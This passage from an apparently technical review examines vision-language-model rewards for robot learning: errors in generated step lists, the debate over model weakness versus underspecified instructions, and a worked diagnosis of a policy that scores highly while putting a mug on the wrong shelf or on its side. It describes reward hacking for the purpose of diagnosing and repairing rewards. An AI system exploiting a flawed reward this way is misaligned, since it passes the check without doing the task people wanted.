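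A wrong list of steps creates a new problem, because the progress label rises smoothly to 1 whatever the steps are. Suppose the instruction is to rinse a cup and put it on a rack, but the list contains only "grasp the cup" and "place the cup on the rack". An unrinsed cup placed on the rack then gets the maximum score, and the value-order correlation is still perfect.

Such errors are common in generated labels. Feng and colleagues checked 92,465 recordings and found that only 49% had every step described correctly and every boundary within a second of the right time. One late boundary was enough to fail a recording, so fewer than 51% had a seriously wrong procedure. They used the wider collection for initial training and about 15,000 checked recordings for refinement. Anyone using such a reward should compare the generated steps with the instruction, then score an execution that follows the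 steps but fails the task.

### Weak models or incomplete sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues expected better VLMs to remove most of these failures. The opposing view is that some will remain however good the models become, because a short sentence rarely contains everything its author meant.

The best evidence for the first view comes from changing the model while keeping the videos and instructions the same. On the recordings used in the ablation, τ rose from 0.28 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.52 with Gemini 3.1 Pro for direct grading, and from 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra for Describe and Assess. On the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning time had an average error of 0.63 without a separate description, slightly lower than RoboReward's 0.665. However, Gumbsch and colleagues found that size alone is not enough, since replacing an 8-billion-parameter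 VLM with a 32-billion-parameter version did not substantially improve policies and sometimes made them worse.

The second view is strongest where even perfect vision would not help. No model can tell from the phrase "corresponding container" which of four containers the instruction's author meant, unless it knows the rule from elsewhere. Müller and Kudenko had to correct one instruction to specify the top left burner of a stove. They also describe a choice between an image where the robot has lost its grip but the object is closer to the goal, and one where the grip is firm but the object is farther away. Which image is better depends on how much the author values control of the object, which is not specified in the goal sentence.

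Most well-documented failures fit the first view better. "Open the middle drawer" names the feature that Robometer missed, and a caption about a red cube and a blue sphere states which colour belongs to which object. But researchers usually choose test instructions with a clear right answer, so their benchmarks contain few cases that would support the second view. As models improve, unstated conditions will probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Demonstrations can supply some of those conditions, but only if they include attempts that violate them.

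### A mug on the wrong shelf

Suppose a simulated robot has to "put the blue mug on the top shelf", and the simulator counts a success only if the mug stands upright there. During training, the average predicted reward rises from 0.30 to 0.85, but the true success rate rises only from 10% to 15%. In 70% of attempts, the mug ends up on the lower shelf. A copy of the policy trained on the true reward instead succeeds 80% of the time, so the robot can reach the top shelf and the fault is in the learned reward.

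The researcher renders 50 pairs of final scenes that differ only in which shelf holds the mug. The gap is the average score for the top shelf minus the average for the lower one. Moving a lamp changes the scores by about 0.05, so a gap smaller than that is of little use. Each row of the table represents the original reward with one change.

| Change | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| A second camera | 0.03 |
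| "Not on the lower shelf" added to the instruction | 0.04 |
| The same model describes the scene, then grades the description | 0.45 |
| The simulator supplies the description, and the model grades it | 0.48 |

People can name the correct shelf from the original images, so the camera shows enough. The original instruction already names the top shelf, and stressing it barely helps. The model's own descriptions work almost as well as the simulator's, which means that the encoder preserves the mug's position. If the gap had been 0.05 with the model's descriptions and 0.48 with the simulator's, the most likely causes would have been the encoder and the description prompt. As a control, the researcher changes only "top" to "lower" in the descriptions. The score falls by 0.44, so the improvement comes from the shelf and not from some other detail in the text, and the original score was not using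 this information even though the model could extract it.

After training with the new reward, the robot succeeds 62% of the time and uses the lower shelf in only 4% of executions. In another 28%, the mug is on the top shelf but lying on its side, compared with 2% under the old reward. These executions score 0.90 on average, as high as the successes. The mug is correctly described as lying on its side, but the instruction didn't include the word "upright". Adding it lowers the average score for fallen mugs to 0.40 and leaves the scores for upright mugs unchanged. The robot had used the wrong shelf because of a fault in the scoring, while the fallen mugs came from the wording of the instruction and became common only after the robot had learned to use the top shelf.
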